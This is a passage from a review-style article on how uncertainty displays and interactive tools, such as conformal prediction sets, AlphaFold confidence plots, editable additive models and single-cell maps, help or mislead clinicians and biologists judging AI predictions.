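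Real hospitals differ in equipment and patients as well as in how common a disease is. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their convolutional network from the NIH to Stanford, it missed nearly all oedema and found only 14% of enlarged hearts, compared with 41% at the NIH. Their transformer found more cases of collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) at Stanford, 70% compared with 50%. The thresholds were unchanged in these tests, but shifts this large would probably make the scores poorly calibrated too, and correcting that also requires local cases with known diagnoses.

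Users are unlikely to notice when an AI's confidence is miscalibrated. In an experiment with 126 people, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that most did not recognise how well calibrated their AI was.

### Prediction sets

Another way to show doubt is to list every diagnosis that remains plausible. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how long the list must be. It works with any model that gives each diagnosis a score, even if the scores are poorly calibrated. To build lists that include the true diagnosis 90% of the time, a developer could proceed as follows.

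1. Collect 99 skin lesions with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each lesion a score of one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.82.
4. For a new lesion, list every diagnosis whose own score would be 0.82 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.18.

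If the model gives a new lesion 0.45 for melanoma, 0.40 for naevus, 0.10 for keratosis and 0.05 for anything else, the screen shows melanoma and naevus. With *n* calibration cases and an allowed error rate of *α*, the developer takes the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here *n* is 99 and *α* is 0.1, so the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The method works if the new lesion comes from the same population as the other 99. The score for its true diagnosis is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. A target of 99% would use the 99th smallest score as the cut-off instead of the 90th, which would let in less probable diagnoses and make the lists longer.

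A 95% guarantee is an average over many patients, so a particular patient's chance of having one of the diseases in the set may be higher or lower. For the lesion above, the model's own probabilities for melanoma and naevus add up to only 85%. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a set of two diseases at the 95% level as meaning that the patient has one or the other "with 95% probability", and most doctors would make the same mistake.

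A method can also meet its average target while doing poorly on the disease that matters most. For example, 100 lesions might include 90 naevi and ten melanomas. If the list includes the correct diagnosis for 84 of the naevi and six of the melanomas, the method meets its 90% target, but the correct diagnosis is missing for four of the ten melanomas. Developers can compute a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, but they need enough confirmed cases of each, and these are hard to find for a rare disease.

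The guarantee also fails when the patient population or the equipment changes. If a clinic's new camera leads the model to give true diagnoses lower scores, more than a tenth of those diagnoses will score below 0.18 and be left off the lists, even though the screen will still show a 90% guarantee.

*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) applied prediction sets to models that classify cancers. In 79.7% of the cases where the model's top prediction was wrong, the set still contained the correct label. That figure means little without the size of the sets, because a set that listed every label would always contain the correct one. One patient's set contained three subtypes of breast cancer that differed in HER2, a protein that some cancer drugs target. The researchers interpreted this as a reason to test for HER2 before choosing a treatment. A set like this is more specific than a low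 confidence score, because it shows the doctor which subtypes remain possible.

A set also leaves out how probable each diagnosis is. With the same cut-off, a lesion with probabilities of 0.80 for melanoma and 0.19 for naevus gets the same two-item list as the lesion with 0.45 and 0.40. A dermatologist would probably take a biopsy in both cases, but might book the first patient sooner. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not well defined, and that researchers do not clearly understand how sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty.

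### AlphaFold's colours and error plot

The most widely used confidence display in biology comes with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The second version, published in 2021, gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The viewer in AlphaFold's public database, which holds over 200 million predicted structures, colours each protein by this score.

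| pLDDT | Colour | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Dark blue | Backbone and side chains are probably accurate |
| 70–90 | Light blue | Backbone is probably accurate |
| 50–70 | Yellow | Treat with caution |
| Below 50 | Orange | Do not interpret the shape; the region may have no fixed one |

During training, the network learned to predict how well its structure would match the real one. The match for each residue is the share of its distances to nearby residues that the prediction gets right, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre). A biologist who wants to crystallise a protein can use the colours to decide which loose ends to cut off. A biologist looking for a place where a drug could bind can check whether the pocket is dark blue.

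Because pLDDT depends only on distances to nearby residues, it does not show whether distant parts of the protein are correctly placed relative to each other. Many proteins consist of two or more compact parts, called domains, joined by a flexible link. Both domains can be dark blue even when the predicted angle between them is very unreliable.

The predicted aligned error (PAE) plot, a square with the protein's residues along both axes, fills this gap. The value for residues *i* and *j* is the expected error, in ångströms, in the position of *j* if the predicted and true structures were aligned at *i*. In the database, dark green marks a small error.

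In a protein of 300 residues with one domain at each end, two dark squares along the diagonal mean that the prediction for each domain is reliable in itself. If the other two corners are pale, the biologist should ignore the angle between the domains in the picture. If those corners are dark too, the arrangement of the domains is probably right.

The two displays leave out a lot. An orange stretch could be naturally floppy, or could have a fixed shape that AlphaFold failed to find. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, but the picture shows only one. Neither display reliably shows the effect of a mutation, because a single changed residue that severely disrupts the real protein may barely change the predicted shape or its colours. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's structures with experimental data in 2023. Many matched closely, but even some very high-confidence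 parts were distorted or had the wrong local shape, and the researchers recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses.

AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It scores confidence for each atom and extends the PAE plot across all the molecules in the complex. It reports ipTM, a single score for confidence in how the parts are arranged, introduced in a 2021 version for protein complexes. Users generally treat a prediction with an ipTM above 0.8 as reliable and one with an ipTM below 0.6 as a probable failure.

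AlphaFold 3's predicted structures are in one respect easier to misread than AlphaFold 2's. AlphaFold 2 drew disordered regions as long, loose ribbons that looked wrong at a glance. AlphaFold 3 can draw a neat but false structure there, usually with very low confidence, so a user who ignores the confidence colours can no longer rely on the shape as a warning.

AlphaFold's developers could train and check its confidence scores against a large archive of experimentally determined structures. Most medical AI teams have no comparable archive. Biologists can also usually test an important prediction in the laboratory before relying on it, whereas radiologists have to act on most predictions without such a test.

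### A 272-person experiment on what to tell users

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article about physicians' use of AI, argues that overall accuracy, the figure hospitals usually get when they buy an AI system, is the wrong one to give them. It draws on an experiment with 272 people in which decisions improved when people were told the AI's accuracy on similar past cases, but not when they were told its overall accuracy. According to the article, accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong.

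In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited US adults, not physicians, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants used details such as age, job and education to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, a task that needs no training. After every answer they learned whether it was right, which seldom happens in a clinic.

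One group worked without AI. The other four saw an AI's prediction, either alone or with its overall accuracy (80%), its confidence, or its accuracy on similar people. To estimate accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to separate the AI's correct predictions from its errors. Each end point of the tree contained people with similar details, and the screen showed the share of them for whom the AI had been right.

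The table gives the average scores. The last three columns show how each addition changed the odds that a participant would follow the AI, compared with seeing the prediction alone. These figures are calculated from the researchers' regression results.

| Display | Correct answers | AI right | AI wrong and unsure | AI wrong and confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
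| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | × 1.3 | × 1.4 | × 1.3 |
| With confidence | 82.5% | × 2.1 | × 0.6 | × 2.8 |
| With accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | × 2.2 | × 0.6 | × 1.9 |

The results support the first half of the 2026 account. People who saw the overall accuracy did not score significantly higher than those without AI, while people who saw the accuracy on similar people did. But people who saw an ordinary confidence score did at least as well as that second group, which the article's abstract leaves out.

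The claim about confident errors does not fit the original results. When the AI was confident and wrong, people who saw its accuracy on similar cases were more likely to follow it than people who saw the prediction alone. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers had chosen cases where both the confidence score and the accuracy on similar cases were misleadingly high. The increase was smaller than with the confidence score, but the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant.

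Both figures helped when they were accurate and made things worse when they were not. In this experiment, the AI erred on eight of the 40 people, and the figures were misleading for four of those eight. The tree was right only 66% of the time about whether the AI had erred. A real system could do better or worse, depending on how well its developers can predict its mistakes.

### Doubt in the mammography room

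The clearest attempt to bring this idea to clinicians is a mammography system that Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the system's three zones: reliable positive AI results, reliable negative results, and uncertain results, for which the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

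| | Without AI | Standard AI | AI with reliability zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (sensitivity) | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative readings that were correct | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, did not differ significantly, and neither did the overall AUC. (The article's summary gives the highest sensitivity as 93%.)

These gains are probably too large to expect in practice. When radiologists worked without AI, a third of the mammograms they read as negative showed cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so the test set must have contained a much higher proportion of cancers. A rise of 33 points in sensitivity with no loss of specificity should raise the AUC considerably. The lack of a significant difference suggests that the study was small or that specificity fell by an amount the study could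 not detect. Bahl called for larger reader studies. The published figures also do not separate cases by whether the AI was right, so they can't show that the zones reduced automation bias.

Telling radiologists to use their own judgement helps only if that judgement is good in cases where the AI is unsure. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that confidence scores did not improve people's decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that people also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. For example, a faint cancer in dense tissue may well be hard for both the radiologist and the model to detect.

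The reliable zones carry a different risk. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people checking facts online put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. A radiologist who did the same in the "reliable negative" zone would save time on most women, but would be less likely to find the few cancers the system had wrongly placed there.

### Other tests with experts

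Several smaller studies show that experts can react differently to displays of uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of AI-drawn outlines of diseased areas on spinal MRI scans. When the model's uncertainty was displayed, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the time per review fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose most among the residents, from 2.8 to 3.7. The physicians may have used the display to go straight to the edges the model was uncertain about, or they may have checked less. The trust ratings and review times are consistent with either explanation.

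Showing uncertainty can instead lower users' confidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), expert users were significantly less confident in their decisions when they were shown a forecast's uncertainty. Adding the forecast's past performance did not significantly restore their confidence. Lower confidence can be appropriate, since a scheduler who knows that a forecast is unreliable should be less sure of the rota. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, a study with written cases, additional information about an AI did not significantly change physicians' confidence in their decisions.

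Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, looked directly at wrong advice. Their system compresses an input into a short list of numbers, tries to rebuild the input from that list, and measures the difference. Inputs unlike the training data are hard to rebuild, so a large difference suggests an unreliable prediction. The system then gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most to the prediction:

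uncertainty = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × |*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ|,

where *x*ⱼ is one part of the input, *x̂*ⱼ is the rebuilt version, and *w*ⱼ is its share of the total attribution. Because the result is a sum, the screen can also show which parts the doubt comes from. For one person whom the model wrongly predicted to have lung cancer, the largest contribution came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist commented that a yes or no was not enough, and that doctors would need to know how much he smoked. That is advice a clinician can act on.

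Five medical experts then judged nine predictions about images of blood cells. Six of the predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with these in 12 of 30 responses (40%), even though they could see the uncertainty score. However, the score was low for three of the six, so it gave the experts no reason to doubt them. The experiment also had no comparison without scores, so it doesn't show whether the scores reduced overreliance.

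When the experts saw where the uncertainty came from, their confidence tended to fall for wrong predictions with high uncertainty and rise for correct ones. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed. Confidence rose in four responses, and in all four the experts said the explanation matched their own doubts about the image. An explanation of the model's uncertainty can therefore make someone more confident in a wrong answer, as other explanations can.

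More detail about uncertainty does not always help. In a large experiment with advice from language models, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors.

A hospital can also use uncertainty to decide who reads a case, without asking the reader to interpret it. Dutch researchers tested this for screening mammography with a model that estimated both the probability of cancer and how uncertain that probability was. Radiologists would read only the examinations on which the model was too uncertain. Applied retrospectively to more than 40,000 examinations, the strategy cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing how many women were recalled or how many cancers were found, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*. Radiologists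 can't over-rely on a confidence score if they never see it. But no radiologist would check the confident cases, so the calibration of the uncertainty estimate would matter even more, and the hospital would have to keep testing it as its equipment and patients changed.

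## Interactive tools for questioning a prediction or correcting a model

Interactive tools let clinicians investigate a doubtful prediction, whereas a confidence score only indicates how much to doubt it. A clinician might change a blood result to see how the predicted risk changes, click on a risk factor to see the measurements behind it, or compare the patient with others. A few tools also let an expert change the model itself.

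### Changing an input and watching the risk

A what-if control lets a clinician change one of the patient's values and see the model's new prediction beside the old one. Unlike with SHAP, the clinician chooses the comparison, which may show that the change makes no difference to the prediction.

A tool that lets doctors change a patient's data and see how the prediction responds can expose a bad model. If a doctor doubles a patient's creatinine, a marker of poor kidney function, and the predicted risk of kidney failure stays the same, something is probably wrong with the model. The same is true if the risk jumps when the doctor changes only the name of the ward.

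But like an altered image, a what-if control shows how the model responds, not what a treatment would do. Suppose a model predicts death in hospital partly from whether the patient is receiving oxygen. Sicker patients get oxygen, so the model links oxygen with death. Switching that input to "no" therefore lowers the predicted risk, even though taking the patient off oxygen could kill him.

Changing one value at a time can also describe a patient who could not exist. For example, haemoglobin and haematocrit rise and fall together because both reflect the amount of red cells in the blood. If a user halves one and leaves the other unchanged, the model predicts from a combination absent from its training data, and the result may be meaningless.

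### How asthma came to look protective

The best-known case of experts spotting a model's error by reading the model began in the mid-1990s, when a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying.

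The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients who needed that care. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It could have fixed that problem, but it could not tell what else the networks had learned, so it chose logistic regression for use on patients.

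Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to data from the project with a generalised additive model. Such a model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here *p* is the probability of death, *β*₀ is the baseline, and *f*ⱼ is the curve for input *j*, such as age. To score a patient, the software reads the height of each curve at the patient's value and adds the heights. The last sum covers pairs of inputs that matter in combination, such as age and cancer, and the researchers draw each pair as a coloured grid. These curves and grids are the model itself, unlike SHAP contributions.

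This openness did not reduce accuracy. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352, using 46 inputs and the ten most useful of the 1,035 possible pairs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees.

The curves again showed asthma lowering the risk, and showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the team believes that the 1990s neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based method had produced no rule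 about it.

Suppose a patient's curves add up to −1.5, which is a risk of 18%, and the erroneous asthma term contributes −0.3 of that. Without that term, the total is −1.2, or a risk of 23%. If the hospital admits patients whose risk is above 20%, he is not admitted because of the error. A what-if control on this model would show his risk rising when the user removes his asthma.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the use. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the same model would suit a health insurer, which only wants to know who will die under the usual care. Testing on held-out patients would not reveal the problem, because those patients also received the usual care and learning the pattern therefore improves the model's score.

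The curves also exposed oddities in the heart rate data. The rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, which meant that it was either normal or not measured, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A what-if slider set to 80 would still show a risk, based on a part of the curve with no patient data.

Experts can miss errors when they check a model by reading its curves. The asthma error was easy to spot because the effect ran in the wrong direction, but a curve that was only slightly too low would attract no attention. The number of curves can also be a problem. An expert can go through the pneumonia model's 56 terms in one sitting, but Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000. They suggest sorting these by importance, which would leave most of them unread.

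### Editing the curve

A bad curve in an additive model is simple to repair once an expert has found it. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't change their average score. Wang, Kale and colleagues introduced a drawing tool for such repairs in *GAM Changer* (2021), and their fuller account, *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), describes doctors using it.

The user picks an input and selects a stretch of its curve. They can then drag that stretch up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it with its neighbour or delete the effect. They can also force the curve to rise steadily. The software does this with the smallest change possible, giving more weight to values that many patients share.

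In the pneumonia model, the team set the effect of asthma to zero. It also raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had dropped to that of people about 30 years younger. The tool has several safeguards for such edits. One panel recalculates the model's accuracy after every change, for all patients or only those affected. Raising the risk for patients over 100 lowered accuracy by 0.0004, because the model now wrongly classed two of the 28 affected patients as high-risk. A second panel lists what the affected patients have in common, and in this case they were disproportionately women. A third keeps a history of edits, each with a note of the reason, so that anyone can undo them. The user has to confirm every edit before saving the model.

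The accuracy panel is the weakest of these safeguards because it tests the edited model on the same kind of data that produced the flaw. Removing the asthma effect should make the model fit those data slightly worse, but so would a mistaken edit. Experts can use the panel to spot a drastic change, but they still need their medical knowledge to decide whether an edit is right.

A doctor on the team had trained a model on the records of 26,564 children to predict which of them would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor then used such knowledge to edit the model's risk curves. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between about 39.4 and 40°C, where the doctor suspected that colleagues had delayed treatment while waiting to see whether a fever drug worked, so the doctor flattened the dip. The doctor kept a plateau in the curve for breathing rate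 at moderately raised rates, because many children breathe that fast with asthma or bronchiolitis and do not need treatment for sepsis.

Other edits reflected the doctor's preferences. The predicted risk fell at very low blood pressures, where many readings are probably measurement errors, but the doctor raised it anyway, preferring a false alarm to a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that they might do the opposite in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

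Users can edit a model to match a mistaken belief as easily as a correct one. People who live past 100 may really survive pneumonia unusually well, in which case the edit removed a real pattern. Seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model disagreed about what to change. Five thought it made sense that applicants with very little debt were less likely to repay, because such people often have no experience of borrowing, but two of the five still raised those applicants' scores. One of the seven worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The researchers accept that their safeguards can't rule out overfitting, bias or deliberate manipulation.

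There is little evidence that editing helps patients. The doctors who used the tool belonged to the research team, and the seven data scientists rated how usable and enjoyable it was. In 2022 a large hospital was due to adapt the edited sepsis model for its own use, but the paper does not compare patients' outcomes under the original and edited versions.

### From a prediction back to the patient's record

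Most clinicians want to check whether a prediction fits one patient's record, and will never edit the model itself. Checking a prediction can be hard because a model's inputs are often summaries. For example, "average heart rate during surgery" might combine hundreds of readings, some taken while a sensor was loose.

*VBridge* (2021) links each input to the original data and arranges the inputs in a hierarchy, so that a clinician can open one group at a time. All four clinicians who gave feedback liked the hierarchy and expected the system to be useful in their work. *RetainVis* (2018) is designed for records of repeated hospital visits. Its developers modified a neural network that processes visits in sequence so users could interact with it, and kept its accuracy close to that of the original. They present RetainVis as a tool for exploring records and forming new hypotheses, which is closer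 to research than to making decisions about a patient.

AICare, whose trust questionnaire came up earlier, combines several of these ideas. The main chart shows how the patient's predicted risk has changed from visit to visit. Clicking on a risk factor in the list beside the chart lays that factor's history over the risk curve. If the risk rose in March, a doctor can see whether albumin fell in the same month. A language model writes a short summary with advice. Another screen plots an input's values against the predicted risk across a sample of patients.

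Sheng and colleagues describe comparing a patient with a cohort as an established habit in clinical decisions, but this version needs care because the screen plots the model's predictions rather than the patients' actual outcomes. If the model wrongly treated asthma as protective in everyone, a patient with asthma would fit the pattern, and the comparison would appear to confirm the error.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* tested AICare with 13 participants from nephrology and three from obstetrics, including doctors, nurses and students. The nephrology group judged whether patients on long-term dialysis would die within a year, and the obstetrics group judged the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. Each participant assessed five cases with AICare and five with an ordinary display of the same records, in either order. The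 researchers report accuracy only for the eight participants at one hospital, and the counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

| | Ordinary display | AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (0–100) | 47.5 | 41.6 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.29 | 3.71 |
| Seconds per case | 113 | 118 |
| Correct answers, five senior staff | 14 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Correct answers, three junior staff | 11 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

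Workload fell and confidence rose, both significantly. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, a difference of four answers that could easily be due to chance. The model alone was right on 80% of the ten cases.

In screen recordings of 12 participants, senior staff examined points on the risk curve about three times as often as junior staff. The researchers conclude that experts test the system's logic while novices rely on it. This is plausible, but the recordings include only three junior staff. The researchers also define juniors as having up to five years' experience, yet the participant list shows only one such person among the eight in the accuracy comparison, so it is unclear how they grouped the staff.

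In interviews, some participants described catching a fault. A chief physician noticed that the written summary mentioned disease of the digestive system when the record had a zero for it. Another objected to the importance the model gave to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function. A doctor was surprised by the weight the model gave to sodium and took it as a prompt to read the literature. All three reacted to an explanation that looked odd, and it is unclear from the interviews whether the predictions were also wrong.

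AICare has no what-if control yet, though its developers plan to add one.

### Whether these controls help clinicians catch errors

None of the studies of clinicians in this section compared how often people caught wrong predictions with and without the interactive tool. The AICare experiment came closest, because the researchers deliberately included cases that the model got wrong, but they did not report the results for those cases separately. Researchers could test this directly by giving doctors the pneumonia model with the asthma error left in, adding a what-if control for half of them, and counting how many in each group still sent patients with asthma home.

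For some decisions, it is hard to say what counts as an error. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023) had 24 intensive care clinicians make treatment decisions for real sepsis cases with an AI's recommendations. Explanations generally raised their confidence in the AI. Some clinicians ignored the advice and some followed it, but many "negotiated", following one part of a recommendation and rejecting or postponing another. For example, a doctor might start the suggested drug to raise blood pressure but wait before giving more fluid.

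An acceptance rate can't record a clinician's decision to follow only part of a recommendation. Neither can the correction and resistance rates, which require a single answer that is right or wrong. Practice in sepsis varies widely, and a patient can die after the best possible treatment, so the outcome often won't show whether a clinician who rejected half of a recommendation caught an error or made one.

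*The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust* (Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2020 experiment in which 47 intensive care physicians in Israel each judged three patients who might have bacteraemia, a bacterial infection of the blood. The cases had known correct answers, but the physicians were shown no wrong predictions. One group saw the ten inputs that mattered most to the algorithm. A second saw the measurements that doctors usually use, with their normal ranges. The third saw the same measurements as the second but first had to type the patient's values into the system, which was the form of interactivity being tested.

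The physicians' agreement with the predictions did not differ between the groups. Those who rated the system as more interactive also reported more trust in it, but someone who likes a system may well rate everything about it highly. Being assigned to the interactive version did not increase their trust. This is unsurprising, because copying numbers into a form is tedious and gives a doctor no way to question the prediction.

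Showing the algorithm's own inputs lowered trust, though the result was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05). The researchers think the unfamiliar inputs reminded physicians that the algorithm was a black box. However, the group that saw these inputs did not see the table of familiar measurements, and its absence may explain the lower trust instead. Since every prediction was accurate, lower trust could only have led to underreliance.

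Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, observed five psychologists at a Danish internet clinic as they talked through four invented patients while using a model that predicts which of four treatments a patient needs. The software runs the model 100 times, with a random 5% of the network switched off each time, and draws the spread of probabilities for each treatment as a shape that is short and fat when the runs agree and long and flat when they don't. Below these shapes, the screen shows the inputs for and against the prediction, and users can click to see the patient's answers to each questionnaire.

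The psychologists often mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they read the shapes correctly. One said they would look for the "big round shape" and see where it sat on the scale. Another pointed out that the bar chart of questionnaire totals could mislead, because the questionnaires have different maximum scores.

The tool proved most useful for a man who was afraid of bridges and heights. He scored low on every questionnaire the psychologists usually relied on, and several of them overlooked his answer that he had a phobia until they opened the explanation for the model's prediction. "Oh, didn't see that," one said. The tool helped the psychologists notice their own oversight, which is valuable but is the reverse of a human catching the model's error.

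All five psychologists missed having the patients' own written descriptions, which the model does not use. Those descriptions might mention suicidal thoughts or a problem that the clinic can't treat. No what-if control or list of contributions can reveal an error caused by missing information. The psychologists seemed to understand this, since they were willing to let the model send clear cases to an interview but not turn anyone away.

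They were less guarded when the model agreed with them, and several trusted it more as a result. However, the researchers had trained it on 1,068 earlier patients, counting the treatments chosen by the clinic's own psychologists as the correct answers. A model trained this way will tend to agree with the clinic's staff, even where they are habitually wrong. One of the five saw the problem: "But who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well."

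## Visual tools for biologists and drug researchers

As with AlphaFold's structures, biologists can often test a prediction before relying on it, and they usually have days or weeks to decide whether to do so. The interface mainly has to help them choose which predictions to test. *molIEreVIS* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) describes how drug researchers make this choice. The researchers start from a ranked list of diseases that a known drug mechanism might treat and look for anything odd in the ranking. They then read the evidence behind a few candidates, compare it with outside knowledge, and send the most promising ones for laboratory tests.

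Errors are harder to count here than in a reader study, because often nobody yet knows the right answer. If a researcher accepts a wrong prediction, the experiment will probably expose it, but a correct prediction that the researcher rejects is not tested, so the mistake stays hidden. Testing people on predictions with known answers avoids this problem, but very few developers have done so.

### Flat maps of cells

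Single-cell sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, so each cell is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Biologists usually compress the data to a few dozen dimensions and then use t-SNE or UMAP to draw the cells on a flat map. Cells of the same type tend to appear close together, in a group separate from other types.

Both algorithms try to keep neighbours together. For each pair of cells, t-SNE computes a number *p* that is large if the cells are close in the data, and a matching number *q* from their positions on the map. It then moves the points to reduce

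cost = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*).

If two true neighbours have a *p* of 0.1 but the map puts them so far apart that *q* is 0.001, the pair adds 0.46 to the cost. Two unrelated cells drawn side by side, with these values reversed, contribute only about −0.005. The algorithm therefore gives much more weight to keeping neighbours together than to how far apart it places other cells. UMAP links each cell to its nearest neighbours, pulls linked cells together and pushes random other pairs apart. With both methods, the width of the gap between two clusters means little.

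No algorithm could preserve all the distances between cells in a flat drawing. Suppose four cells are each one unit from the other three. The first three, A, B and C, form an equilateral triangle on the page. The only other point on the page that is one unit from both A and B is 1.73 units from C, so the fourth cell would have to sit above the page, as the tip of a pyramid. The distortion grows with the number of cells. A flat drawing of 10,000 equidistant cells that keeps every pair at least one unit apart has to be about 100 units across.

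In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) found more than 2.5 million sets of three to eight equidistant cells in data from mouse embryos. Some sets were tightly packed and others widely spread, but both looked equally scattered on the UMAP plot.

They also compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the full data. The average Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of the different cells on the two lists that appear on only one of them, was consistently above 0.7. Two lists that share 14 cells have a distance of about 0.7 (32 of 46 cells), so the typical map kept somewhat fewer than half of a cell's neighbours, not 30%.

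Such distortions can lead to wrong conclusions. Biologists often merge data sets from different laboratories and use a map to judge whether the cells have mixed properly. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells with two competing methods, which mixed the cells about equally well in the full data. But on the maps, one method seemed to have mixed them well and the other hardly at all. In another test, a cell population appeared to exist in only one of two groups of embryos at some settings for the number of neighbours UMAP considers, but not at others.

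Chari and Pachter's most famous demonstration is a program that arranges cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well a map preserves distances between and within cell types, the elephant map scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP. They concluded that maps like those made by t-SNE and UMAP are counterproductive for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these figures but objected to the measures, which assess only how well a map preserves distances. They calculated what share of a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map belonged to its own cell type. This share was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 62% for the elephant and for a simple linear projection. The cell-type labels came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, so they repeated the test on simulated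 cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

Both sets of results can be true, because a map could shuffle all the cells within each type and still score 100% on the second measure. Lause and colleagues also found that the maps kept fewer than 40% of a cell's ten true nearest neighbours. A map is therefore fairly good evidence of a cell's type, but poor evidence of which cells within that type are most alike. Similarity within a type matters to biologists who use maps to trace how one cell develops into another. The simulation also shows only that t-SNE and UMAP separate types that exist. They can also create false islands. Chari and Pachter showed that UMAP broke a continuous, rolled-up sheet of points into pieces.

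Although their titles suggest more disagreement, both sides advise against calculating anything from positions on the map, and Lause and colleagues want biologists to check any pattern they find there in the full data. For merged data sets, that means counting how many of each cell's neighbours in the full data come from the other laboratory. For a supposed new cell type, biologists can check whether the genes that should mark it are active only in those cells.

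The remaining disagreement is whether a distorted picture is a good place to start. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) defends the practice with cases in which a map led researchers to something unexpected, such as a common precursor of two cell types. These successes are real, but nobody counted how often maps led researchers to something false.

Newer software marks the doubtful parts of a map. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (2024) flags cells whose neighbours on the map differ too much from their neighbours in the data, and uses the flags to choose better settings. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) introduces a package for exploring where a map stretches or squeezes the data. *Seeing what the AI is thinking* (Wei, Haidinger and colleagues, 2022) presents BioDive 2.0,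 a virtual-reality program that places each cell's microscope image at its position in the embedding, so that biologists can see whether neighbouring cells look alike. The short abstract reports no evaluation.

The dispute has been about geometry, and neither Chari and Pachter nor Lause and colleagues tested whether biologists draw fewer false conclusions with one kind of display than with another.

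### DNA drawn as letters of different heights

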